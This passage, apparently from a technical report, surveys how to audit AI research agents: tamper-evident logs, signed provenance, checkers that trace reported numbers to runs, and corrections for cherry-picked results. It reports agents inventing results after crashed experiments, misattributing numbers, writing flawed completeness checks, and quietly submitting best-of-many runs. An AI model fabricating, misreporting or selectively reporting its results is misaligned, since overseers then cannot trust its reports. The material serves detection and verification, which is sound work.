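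A dishonest project could also keep two versions of its log, publish hashes of both, and later show whichever has the better results. Each version would be a valid chain with an outside timestamp. To prevent this, Bindschaedler and colleagues have each recorder announce in advance where its hashes will appear and under which identity. If two hashes then claim the same place in the sequence, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

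### Merkle trees and transparency logs

To check a hash chain from the start, a reader needs every entry, which is inconvenient for a long log and impossible if some entries are confidential. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the entries in pairs. With four entries, it works as follows:

- Hash each entry to get H1, H2, H3 and H4.
- Hash H1 and H2 together to get H12, and H3 and H4 together to get H34.
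- Hash H12 and H34 together to get the root.

The project publishes only the root. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, it gives the reader entry 2, H1 and H34. The reader computes H2 from the entry, then H12, then the root, and compares the result with the published root. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so 20 hashes are enough for a log of a million entries. Maria could show a reviewer the record of run-042 without showing the prompts of an unrelated project in the same log.

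A transparency log is a public Merkle tree, run by a third party, that only grows. The best-known examples are the logs of Certificate Transparency, which record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The operator regularly signs and publishes the current root, and can provide a short proof that the entries behind an older root are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Anyone who kept last month's root can detect a later edit to those entries, even without a copy of the log.

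The operator could still show different trees to different people. Each tree would be valid on its own, so those people would discover the deception only if they compared roots.

### Records signed by the machine that did the work

A published hash shows when a record existed but not who wrote it. A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote it, because it shows that the record was signed with a particular secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check this. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, a system for sealing records of agent runs, acknowledges that a key holder can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it. So if the agent can read the key file, its signature is no better evidence than its own claim that the record is accurate.

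Software companies face the same question when they download a program that someone else built. A common way to answer it is a signed statement in the in-toto format, which connects the hash of a file to a claim about how it came to exist. For an experiment, the content of such a statement might be (simplified and invented):

```
file:      predictions.csv, SHA-256 3f72…
command:   python train.py --config reviews.yaml --lr 0.0003 --seed 12
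inputs:    commit 7c1e9a4; reviews.csv, SHA-256 b81f…
made by:   university cluster, job 58213
signature: made with the cluster's key
```

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that grades such statements mainly by who produces them. Its *Build* requirements define four levels, and the right-hand column below shows how they apply to run-042.

| Level | Requirement for a software build | Equivalent for run-042 |
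|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A number in a table |
| 1 | The build software generates a record of who built the file, how, and from what; it needs no signature | The launch script writes a record that the agent could edit |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates the record and signs it | The cluster writes and signs the record |
| 3 | The platform also keeps its signing key away from the build steps and stops builds from influencing one another | Neither the agent nor `train.py` can reach the key or interfere with another run |

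SLSA describes level 1 provenance as useful against mistakes but trivial to forge. At level 2, forgery requires a deliberate attack, which may still be easy. At level 3, it requires exploiting a vulnerability that is beyond most adversaries' abilities. The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for research agents, because the agent no longer writes its own record.

This scheme suits experiments less well than software builds, because runs often depend on one another legitimately. For example, run-050 read the learning rate that run-035 had saved in `best_lr.json`. A level 3 platform for experiments would have to allow this and list the file and its hash among run-050's inputs. According to SLSA, level 3 also usually requires significant changes to existing platforms, so a university group is more likely to reach level 2, by using a shared cluster that signs its job records.

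### Tamper-evident logs for agents, and their cost

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades the protection of agent logs on a similar scale. Level 0 has no protection. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes connect them. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds signatures. The scale gives no separate credit for an outside copy, so a log could reach the top level even if its operator holds the signing key and could rewrite and re-sign the whole chain.

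The paper also reports the delay added by Aegis, a program that keeps such a log. Aegis checks every tool call before an agent may execute it and writes a signed and chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a user wouldn't notice. The delay includes the network connection and the safety check, so the record accounts for only part of it.

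Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the time and storage needed for the record alone. An ordinary log took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, and their complete system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Preparing each outside hash took about another 30 milliseconds, once every 100 events. Most of the events were synthetic, and the real ones came from only five agent sessions with 38 events in total. Even if the true figures were ten times higher, recording a session with 10,000 tool calls would take about 35 seconds, most of it spent on the outside hashes, and about 50 megabytes of storage.

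A chain can also remain valid after data is legitimately deleted. For example, a project may have to erase a customer's address from a review in a prompt. In *aiAuthZ*, each row's hash covers a hash of the content rather than the content itself, so the operator can erase the content without breaking the chain. The system records the erasure as a new row.

Few tools offer this protection, even though it adds little overhead. In June 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven agent-tracing tools, including MLflow and Weights & Biases, and found none that used cryptography to make later changes to stored traces detectable. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. Thirteen kept no append-only log. The other three kept logs that the framework itself wrote, and only one of those logs had a checksum.

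### An intact record can still be false or incomplete

A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If entry 2 had contained 851 from the beginning, every hash would be correct and the outside timestamp would be genuine. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with Aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its record and made the harness falsify entries as it wrote them. The harness left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in 14 others. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

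A signature can show that a record has not changed since it was signed, but not that it was accurate or complete at that point. Agents have sometimes falsified records of their own work while writing them. Records can also be incomplete without any bad intent. When a model asked for several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. With one of the models tested, this or a similar rejection left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs. Signing those records would not have revealed the gaps.

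The same limit applies to omissions. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves nothing to hash. If the agent ran seeds 14 to 20 outside the launcher, the chain would contain entries for seeds 11 to 13 and have no gap. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) therefore separates integrity from completeness. To support a claim that its logs are "complete and tamper-proof", an organisation would need signatures and a chain that match a checkpoint held by another party, and also a comparison with a record that the agent doesn't write. Even then, it could show only that tampering would be detectable, and only for events that the other record covers.

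Dai and colleagues kept a separate, chained log of the traffic between harness and model and timestamped it with a public service. In 84 runs for which they had fixed all the rules beforehand, comparing this log with the run's own log exposed 64 of 66 alterations. Because the operator of the second log could also be dishonest, they obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched the log exactly.

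For training runs, a reader can check the log against the invoice for rented GPUs. If the log lists three runs of 19 minutes each and the invoice shows three hours on the same machine, about two hours are unaccounted for. An intact hash chain would not reveal this gap. The invoice can't show what the agent did in that time, and there may be an innocent explanation, such as a machine left switched on.

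## Can each reported number be traced to the run that produced it?

A complete, signed log of runs 041 to 043 doesn't help a reader if the paper reports the wrong number. An agent can make two kinds of error when it reports results in a paper. The first is a misattributed number, which exists in the agent's files but belongs to another experiment, metric or run. For example, 84.8% is the score of run-043 alone, so it would be misattributed if the paper gave it as the mean of three seeds. The second is a number with no source run, meaning that no recorded run produced it. If the paper reported 86.3% and nothing in the project had scored 86.3%, the agent might have invented the figure, copied it from someone else's paper, or deleted the run.

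A misattributed number and a number with no source look the same in a results table. The author can correct the first from the files, but the second may mean that the experiment never took place.

### Invented results in the systems of 2024 and 2025

The AI Scientist, made by Sakana AI, was one of the first systems to write complete machine-learning papers. According to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 evaluation by Beel, Kan and Baumgart found hallucinated numerical results and experiments that didn't support the stated conclusions. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes more failures of the same system. Five of 12 proposed experiments never ran because of coding errors. One paper claimed better training efficiency although the new method needed 23% more computing operations and 18% more time. In another project,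 the plan was to repeat a test with several settings. Later versions of the code used only one, but the paper still described them all.

The most quoted figure from that period is that coding agents fabricate or invalidate their results in 80% of cases. It comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 201 open-ended research tasks, but is based on only ten of them. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carried out the experiments for those ten. In eight, an automated judge found that the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. The judge consisted of two language models, one of which was also Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

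Human reviewers noticed some of the same problems from the papers alone. One pointed out that random sampling should score about 0.5 on a certain test, but the paper reported 0.65. The automated judge, which could also read the code and logs, found more cases. When the researchers read the logs, they saw a common cause. When an experiment crashed or a software package was missing, the agent generated plausible results instead of reporting the failure, even when its instructions forbade this.

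Run lineage might not have exposed these numbers as simulated, since running a script that writes simulated scores to a results file still counts as a real source run. A reader would have to open the script to see that it trains nothing.

Some later systems don't let the agent run experiments itself. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes a system that starts from one published paper and its code and tries to improve on the method. Its coding agent can read and edit files but can't start Python. The surrounding software launches each script and marks it as faulty if no results file appears, which makes it harder to report a crashed experiment as a success. However, the software writes the paper after the experiments are over and then revises the draft in two further steps, so the wording can still change after the results are fixed. The risks the developers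 observed include fabricated descriptions and the difficulty of detecting them.

### Into the Unknown: 21 of 135 submissions pass

The largest test so far is the benchmark by Lee and colleagues in which agents wrote follow-ups to scientific papers. Nine agents each attempted 15 problems with no time limit and had to submit the paper, code and logs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged each of the 135 submissions four times against a checklist. To pass the integrity check, a submission had to satisfy every item, with at least three of the four judgments agreeing on each.

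Only three agents had any submissions that passed. GPT-6 Astra had 11, GPT-5.6 Sol had 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 4, which makes the total of 21. The other 114 failed for these reasons, and many failed for more than one:

| Reason for failing | Submissions |
|---|---|
| The paper and the code don't match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent didn't complete | 68 |
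| The agent used held-out test data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported results of the baseline method | 15 |
| Results typed into the code and presented as computed | 2 |

Requiring every item to pass makes the result look worse than the individual papers are. Each submission had about 18 integrity items, and an agent with an independent 90% chance of satisfying each one would pass all 18 only about 15% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied 90% of its items, but only 4 of its 15 submissions passed. The rule explains only part of the result, since six of the nine agents had no submission that satisfied even 90% of the items.

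The official judge was also the model behind the best-scoring agent, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and checklist. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12, and the official judge had passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22 of the 30. Both found the fewest faults with OpenAI's agents and the most with the open-weight ones, so this order doesn't seem to be due only to bias in the official judge.

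Claude Opus 5.5 was especially lenient towards Anthropic's agents, whose share of failed items fell from 16.7% to 8.1%. That could be favouritism too, but with 30 submissions the difference between companies might be due to chance. The second judge also ran in a different harness with different access to files. Nobody has manually checked the 438 items on which the two judges disagreed, so it is unclear which judge is more accurate. Lee and colleagues found that their judge agreed with the scientists who had set the problems on whether a paper met its goal, but they didn't ask the scientists to audit the numbers or the logs.

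The order of the agents is therefore more reliable than the figure of 21 out of 135, which a different judge might have doubled.

### When the paper describes a different experiment

To find out what kinds of errors lay behind the failures, Alfaqeeh and colleagues went through the official judgments item by item. They found that 469 of 2,376 integrity items had failed. The failures were most common where the judge had to compare the paper with the work:

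| What the judge checked | Share of checks failed |
|---|---|
| Does the method in the paper match the code? | 52% |
| Do the reported numbers trace to recorded outputs? | 38% |
| Does the paper disclose what the agent held fixed? | 32% |
| Did the agent follow the method it had announced? | 27% |
| Did the agent carry out the work it claims? | 26% |
| Did the agent report results selectively? | 5% |
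| Did the agent type results into the code? | 1% |

The mismatches between paper and code were often small. One paper reported 400 training epochs when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine. A third described a term in its model that the final simulation never applied. In such cases the agent did run an experiment, but the paper describes a slightly different one.

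In an example from Lee and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four kinds of kernel (a mathematical function) at two settings, but the launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that all the runs had finished, and copied the list of expected runs from the launch script instead of the plan. The program therefore reported 41 of 41 runs complete, even though four planned runs were missing.

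Most of these mismatches are easy to find if the run records are good. For the example paper, software could compare the phrase "ten epochs, three seeds" with the configurations of runs 041 to 043 and count the seeds. The difficult ones involve the code. Suppose the paper describes a penalty term that `train.py` defines but never adds to the loss. The configuration may even list the penalty's strength, and somebody has to read the program to find the error.

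### Most unsupported numbers are real but misplaced

The judge's verdicts don't separate misattributed numbers from numbers with no source, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 256 numbers from the papers of 18 submissions by hand. For each number, the annotator saw the surrounding text and the three most similar entries in the agent's result files, and could also open other files.

Of the 256 numbers, 45 turned out to be settings or errors of the extraction software. The other 211 were results:

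| Label | Numbers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | 158 | A result file has this value for the quantity the paper describes |
| Wrong source | 47 | The value occurs only for another experiment, metric, run or statistic |
| Not found | 6 | No file supports the value |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were misattributed. The sample deliberately included many numbers that the team's own software had traced. After correcting for this, the team estimates that about 81% of unsupported numbers in these papers are misattributed.

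The table below shows some of the errors they found.

| In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline |
| A mean over three seeds | In some cases, the value for a single seed |
| An error of 0.144 for a control experiment | 0.1437, the error of a different version of the model |
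| A factor of 1.57 for the extra operations on a quantum computer | A line in a log stating that one step took 1.57 seconds |

Of the six untraced numbers, some came from earlier literature, and the agent seems to have calculated others while writing without saving them. The rest had no plausible source, but the files alone can't prove that the agent made them up.

This result seems to contradict *MLR-Bench*, where invention was the main problem, but the two studies looked for different things. A score from simulated data would count as fabricated in *MLR-Bench*, whereas an annotator could find it in the result files and label it traceable. The agents were also more than a year apart and worked on different tasks. These differences make it too early to conclude that newer agents have stopped inventing results.

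Both annotators were members of the research team, but neither saw the software's verdicts while labelling. They independently labelled 48 of the same numbers and agreed on 93.8%. This figure includes four labels that the main annotator changed after a review against the written rules, each time to the label the other annotator had chosen. When the main annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, 75% stayed the same. All the changes were towards "wrong source", so the team's original labels may, if anything, have been too generous. The numbers come from one benchmark in the computational and physical sciences, and the proportions could differ elsewhere.

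### Why it isn't enough to search for the number

The obvious automatic test searches the agent's files for the reported value. If the paper reports 84.1% and a results file contains 0.841, the number passes. This test does well at finding numbers that have a source, but it misses misattributed numbers because they also appear in the files.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the search accepted all 158 traceable numbers, but also 50 of the 53 unsupported ones. When they changed the last digits of reported numbers to create values that were certainly wrong, the search still found a match for 88% of them.

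An invented number can match a value in an agent's files by chance. There are only a thousand three-decimal values between 0 and 1, so if the files contained 5,000 such numbers, spread evenly at random, an invented one would have a 99% chance of matching at least one of them. Agents save thousands of losses, timings and intermediate scores, so a match is weak evidence that a run produced the reported number unless the file entry also describes the right quantity.

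### The claim-to-evidence checker, step by step

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that looks for the right quantity. It uses fixed rules and no language model, so it gives the same verdict every time.

1. The program collects the numbers in the paper that have a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. For each one it saves the surrounding words or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption. It skips whole numbers, since most are counts or years, and any number with only one significant digit.
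2. It searches the machine-written files, such as logs and tables of results, for values that round to the reported one. It ignores the agent's notes, its code and the paper itself, because a number in the agent's own prose doesn't prove that an experiment produced it.
3. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the words attached to each matching value, such as its label and file name. More shared words give a higher score.
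4. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are wrong values close to the reported one. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If any decoy gets a score at least as high as the real number's, the match could easily be a coincidence.
5. It certifies the number if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than that of every decoy. If there is a match but the score is too low or a decoy does as well, the number is "unattributed". If there is no usable match, it is "untraced".

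The score in step 3 is

score = shared words ÷ √(words in either text × words around the number in the paper)

Suppose the paper contains the sentence "The classifier reaches a test accuracy of 84.1%", whose important words are "classifier", "reaches", "test" and "accuracy". A results file has the entry `test_accuracy: 0.841` for run-042, with the words "results", "run", "test" and "accuracy". They share two of the six different words, so the score is 2 ÷ √(6 × 4), or about 0.41. A training log line that reads `loss 0.841` also matches the value, but it shares no words with the sentence and scores 0.

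One paper in the study reported that an entropy measure had risen to 0.8749 bits. The value matched two entries. The better match, `half_chain_entropy_bits` with 0.87487, scored 0.38, no decoy scored as high, and the program certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder, a part of a neural network. That value matched 24 entries, so a simple search would have accepted it. But the best match was a training setting that scored 0.11, just below the threshold, so the program left the number unattributed. Human annotators had labelled 0.8749 as traceable and 0.1000 as coming from the wrong source.

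The word comparison and the decoys protect against different errors. Without decoys, the program was just as accurate on the hand-labelled numbers and recognised more of the traceable ones, but it certified 18.9% of the deliberately wrong values, compared with 1.3% with decoys. The decoys are therefore needed if invented numbers are suspected, but could be left out if the main worry is misattribution.

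### Compared with a language model

A language model can do the same job. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' written guide, the text around each number and the three most similar file entries, and asked it for a label. They compared the methods on 129 numbers they had not used to adjust the software. Precision is the share of accepted numbers that were traceable, and recall is the share of traceable numbers the method accepted.

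| Method | Accepted | Of these, traceable | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 127 | 94 | 74% | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% |
| Language model | 102 | 91 | 89% | 97% |
| Checker and language model both accept | 52 | 51 | 98% | 54% |

The language model has the same precision as the checker and finds nearly all traceable numbers, but it accepts far more numbers overall, including more wrong ones. In the full set of 211 results, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted 7. All 19 were misattributed, so the language model is weakest at catching the most common error.

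The model also relied on the checker's search to find the three entries it saw. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest running the checker first, then having a language model sort the remaining numbers for a human reader. When the model called a number traceable that the checker had not certified, it was right four times in five.

The table overstates the checker's recall because the sample included many numbers that it had certified. In a separate test on new submissions, after correcting for the sampling, its precision was 95%, but it certified only about a third of the traceable numbers, or 23% of all results in the papers.

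### "Not verified" doesn't mean false

If an agent's paper contained 100 results, then at the rates from the separate test the checker would certify 23 of them, and about 22 of those would be traceable. About 44 of the 77 uncertified results would also be traceable, so a reviewer who treated every uncertified number as untraceable would be wrong about more than half of them.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked at 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, the checker found the right entry but scored it too low, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and many unrelated words. In 6 cases, a decoy matched equally well. In the other 18, a different entry, often a log line, scored highest.

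The checker would have similar problems with the example paper. When testing 84.1%, it would look for the decoy 83.7% and find it, because that is the accuracy of run-041. If both entries have the same label, they get the same score and the checker rejects 84.1%, which is correct. The 84.2% in the table is the mean of three runs. If the agent calculated it while writing the paper, no file contains it, so the checker would mark it untraced, although anyone with the three run records can confirm it in seconds.

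The checker does not cover whole numbers, so it would also have missed the paper that claimed 400 epochs instead of 320. It cannot detect a flawed experiment either, because it certifies a number when a recorded result supports it, whether or not that result is meaningful.

Despite these limits, the checker is useful for comparing agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues applied it to 99 of the 135 submissions. These 99 contained 14,577 numbers in total. The checker ran out of time or space on most of the others because their files were too large.

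| Agent's model | Submissions that passed the integrity check, out of 15 | Integrity items passed | Numbers the checker certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 14% |
| The other six | 0 | 54–67% | 8–17% |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is based on only four submissions and 113 numbers. In the hand-labelled sample, the checker recognised about half of the traceable numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol and about half for the other agents combined, so differences in how the agents format their files probably don't explain the large gaps.

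Claude Opus 5.5 passed slightly more integrity items than GPT-5.6 Sol but had far fewer certified numbers. A possible explanation is that the judge had only two or three items per submission on the traceability of numbers and may have looked mainly at the headline results, which the agent could have reported correctly while being less careful with the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 14 of Claude Opus 5.5's uncertified numbers and found that some were traceable and others had been calculated during writing and not saved. They treat the explanation as a hypothesis because 14 numbers are too few to confirm it.

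### Inserting the numbers from the run records

It would be simpler if nobody had to trace the numbers afterwards. Instead of typing "84.2%", the agent can write a reference to the runs, and a program can fill in the value when it produces the finished paper. The source text of the example paper might then contain this (an invented notation):

```
The classifier reaches a mean accuracy of
{{ mean(test_accuracy, run-041, run-042, run-043) }}
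over {{ count(run-041, run-042, run-043) }} seeds.
```

The program looks up the three accuracies, calculates the average and inserts 84.2%. If run-042 doesn't exist, the program stops with an error, so a number with no source run can't get into the paper this way. If the agent fixes a bug and repeats the three runs under new names, it has to update the references. The program can reject runs that the agent has marked as outdated. The paper's source now includes the averaging step, which had no code in the cell's PROV record.

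Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that inserting values from result files instead of retyping them would remove most of the misattribution they found, but they have not tested this. Many agents in the benchmark already inserted some numbers through macros, which are named placeholders in the source text. If an agent types `84.2` into a macro's definition by hand, the number looks automatically inserted but has no link to a run.

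The agent can also refer to the wrong run. If it writes `run-043` where it means the average of all three runs, the program will insert that run's 84.8% as the mean without raising an error. The source text makes this mistake much easier to find, because "mean accuracy" appears there next to a reference to a single run. Someone with only the finished paper and the result files would have to search for every possible origin of 84.8%.

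For this to work, the program has to reject results that the agent types in directly. It could flag every decimal number in the source text that isn't a reference and prompt the agent to name a run, cite a publication or mark the number as a setting. References can also fill in the number of epochs and the learning rate from the configuration, which would have prevented the error with 400 and 320 epochs.

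Differences between numbers need a reference too. If the paper claims a 2.1-point improvement over the old method, the reference has to name the runs of both methods. The agent still chooses words such as "substantially better".

### Linking claims as well as numbers

A paper also contains conclusions that no single value can express, such as that the new classifier works better on short reviews. Rasheed and colleagues propose linking every important claim to its evidence in a graph. Its nodes are sources, reasoning steps and claims, and its links have types such as "supports" and "contradicts". Each "supports" link has a strength between 0 and 1. PROV can record that a claim came from certain runs, but it has no standard relation for a run that provides evidence against the claim.

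They define four measures of how easily a reader could audit the result:

| Measure | What it means |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to their sources |
| Provenance soundness | Share of citations in which the source really supports the claim |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses |
| Audit effort | Average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim |

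If 34 of the 40 claims in a paper link to a source, its coverage is 85%. A paper can have perfect coverage but low soundness, because a link may lead to a real source that has nothing to do with the claim. Similarly, a reported number may be attributed to a real run that didn't produce it.

Rasheed and colleagues designed their scheme mainly for reports that summarise literature, so a source is a publication with an address and an excerpt. For experiments, the source would be a run record. If the claim about short reviews rests on runs 041 to 043, but an earlier run found no difference, the earlier run would be linked to the claim as "contradicts" and stay visible to the reader.

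The scheme is a proposal, and its worked example illustrates the measures without testing them on real agents. It also depends on a judgment of how strongly each source supports a claim. If a language model makes that judgment, it could be as lenient as Claude Opus 5.5 was with misattributed numbers, and the approved links would make the graph look more reliable than it is.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a related proposal by Yin and colleagues (2026), in which an agent would record, while it works, which files and events belong to which claim. A checker, which Yin and colleagues have not built, could then compare the numbers in the paper with the experiment logs. Because the agent would name each source at the time, the checker would have to confirm one link, whereas a search afterwards has to choose among 24 matching values. The link would still be self-declared, so the checker would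 have to open the file to see whether the value is there and describes the right quantity.

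## Can the record show that results were cherry-picked?

Suppose the agent's paper gives the classifier's accuracy as 84.8% and names run-043 as the source. The run exists, its log is intact, and it classified 848 of the 1,000 test reviews correctly, so a checker that traces numbers to runs would probably certify the figure. But if the agent made twenty runs and reported only the best, 84.8% overstates how well the classifier normally performs. A reader can notice this only if the record includes the runs the paper leaves out.

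### How much luck adds to the best run

The standard deviation measures how far the scores of repeated runs typically lie from their average. For runs 041 to 043, which scored 83.7%, 84.1% and 84.8%, it is 0.56 percentage points.

If scores are normally distributed, about 93.3% of runs score less than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that ten independent runs all do so is 0.933¹⁰, or about one half, so the best of ten equally good runs has about an even chance of scoring more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. On average, it scores 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The table converts this into percentage points for the review classifier and for a coding agent whose score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

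| Equally good runs | Best run above the mean, in standard deviations | Review classifier | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.4 points | 3.8 points |

Most of the gain from reporting only the best run comes from the first few attempts. Three attempts add 0.85 standard deviations, while going from ten to a hundred adds less than 1, so an agent can produce a flattering number without hundreds of hidden runs.

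The 1.5 points for the coding agent are realistic. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found a larger spread even at temperature 0. They collected 60,000 trajectories of agents working on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, with three models, each in two harnesses. The score of a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. They warn that published improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise. Someone who ran an unchanged agent ten times and reported the best run could expect a gain of that size.

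An average over several seeds doesn't rule out selection, because the agent can choose which seeds to report. The best three of ten runs that differ only in seed score on average 1.07 standard deviations above the mean, which is 0.6 points for the classifier. An agent that reported only those three could still truthfully describe the result as a "mean of three seeds".

Lucky results also accumulate when an agent keeps every change that beats the best score so far, as the agent in Safdar and Saadeldin's project did. Suppose an agent tests a hundred changes that have no effect, so that the scores differ only by noise. The first change beats the baseline with probability 1/2, the second beats both earlier scores with probability 1/3, and so on down to 1/101 for the hundredth. These fractions add up to about 4.2, so the commit history would contain about four successive "improvements" on average,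 although nothing had worked. The improvements in Safdar and Saadeldin's network weren't necessarily lucky, but a reader needs the research log, which includes all hundred or so ideas, to judge how many to expect by chance, because the commits alone don't show how many changes were tried.

### Correcting for the number of runs

A reader who knows how many runs there were can allow for this luck. One method comes from finance, where analysts can test thousands of trading strategies on the same historical prices. Bailey and López de Prado (2014) proposed the deflated Sharpe ratio for this situation. The Sharpe ratio divides a strategy's average excess return by how much its returns fluctuate. Their method first estimates the highest ratio that N worthless strategies would be expected to reach, and then tests the best strategy against that value instead of against zero. The estimate, in standard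 deviations, is

expected best ≈ 0.42 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.58 × z(1 − 1/(2.72 × N))

where z(p) is the point on the bell curve below which a share p of all values lies. For N = 20, it gives 0.42 × 1.64 + 0.58 × 2.09, or about 1.90, close to the exact 1.87. The full method also adjusts for the length of the price history and for returns that don't follow a bell curve.

The same idea works for accuracy. Suppose the old classifier averages 83.9%, and the agent's best new variant scores 85.1% on one seed. If the agent tried only that variant, the 1.2-point gain is more than two standard deviations, and a variant with no real advantage would do this well only about 1.6% of the time. If the agent tried twenty variants and none had a real advantage, the best would still be expected to reach about 84.9%, less than 0.2 points below the observed score. The chance that at least one of the twenty would reach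 85.1% by luck is about 28%.

Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting the expected best validation score instead of the single best. A validation score comes from data that researchers use for choosing between versions. The method takes all the scores and calculates how good the best would be, on average, after one try, two tries, and so on. With the three scores of the example:

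| Number of tries | Calculation | Expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (83.7 + 84.1 + 84.8) ÷ 3 | 84.2% |
| 2 | (1 × 83.7 + 3 × 84.1 + 5 × 84.8) ÷ 9 | 84.4% |
| 3 | (1 × 83.7 + 7 × 84.1 + 19 × 84.8) ÷ 27 | 84.6% |

The weights come from counting the possible draws. Of the nine ways to draw two scores with replacement, one has 83.7 as its best, three have 84.1 and five have 84.8. The resulting curve allows a fair comparison between a method tried a hundred times and one tried ten times.

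Both corrections need information that a results table doesn't contain. The deflated ratio needs N and the spread of the scores, and the expected best needs every score. No calculation can recover N from the winning score alone, because 85.1% could be an ordinary result of a good method or the luckiest result of a mediocre one.

N is also hard to count because runs may not be independent. Twenty versions of a program that differ by one line may make nearly the same predictions, so their scores are correlated and picking the best one raises the score less than the table suggests. Twenty retrainings with new seeds are closer to twenty separate draws. If the run list includes code and configurations, a reader can tell which case applies.

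### Ten runs behind a mean of three

Suppose the paper also reports that a variant of the classifier, which reads longer reviews in full, reaches 85.1% as a mean of three seeds. That would beat the original 84.2% by 0.9 points. The links in the record lead to seeds 12, 16 and 19. The complete run list contains ten runs of the variant, all with the same code, data and configuration:

| Seed | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
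|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 84.1 | **85.0** | 83.6 | 84.3 | 83.9 | **85.4** | 84.2 | 83.5 | **84.9** | 84.0 |

The average of all ten is 84.3%, so the improvement shrinks from 0.9 points to 0.1.

The list is also evidence about how the agent chose the seeds. There are 120 ways to choose three seeds out of ten, so if the agent had settled on seeds 12, 16 and 19 before seeing any scores, the chance that they would turn out to be the best three is 1 in 120. This calculation assumes only that no seed is better than another in advance, and the scores don't have to follow a bell curve.

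The conclusion would be weaker if the best three had been seeds 11, 12 and 13. An agent that planned on three runs would naturally use those seeds, and an agent that picked the best three of ten runs would rarely end up with exactly the first three. The start times would then matter more, because an agent that wrote the table before launching the other seven runs could not have chosen from all ten.

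### What agents have done with many runs

InnovationEval, an evaluation by the research organisation Epoch AI, offers the most direct evidence of agents selecting results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from InnovationEval's early results that AI can't yet automate AI R&D. Agents had to discover a new machine-learning technique that matched the gains of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026). SDPO came from a recent human paper the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of SDPO's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

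Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the agents launched many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, though their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Removing the out-of-scope selection left little of the claimed improvement.

Picking the best run separately for each dataset inflates the results more than picking one run for all of them. With five datasets and ten equally good runs, picking the run with the best average gives an expected gain of 1.54 ÷ √5, or about 0.7 standard deviations, because good and bad luck on different datasets partly cancel. If the agent picks the best run for each dataset, the expected gain is the full 1.54 standard deviations on each. The resulting row of scores doesn't come from any single trained model, and a reader can see this in the record because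 the cells link to different runs.

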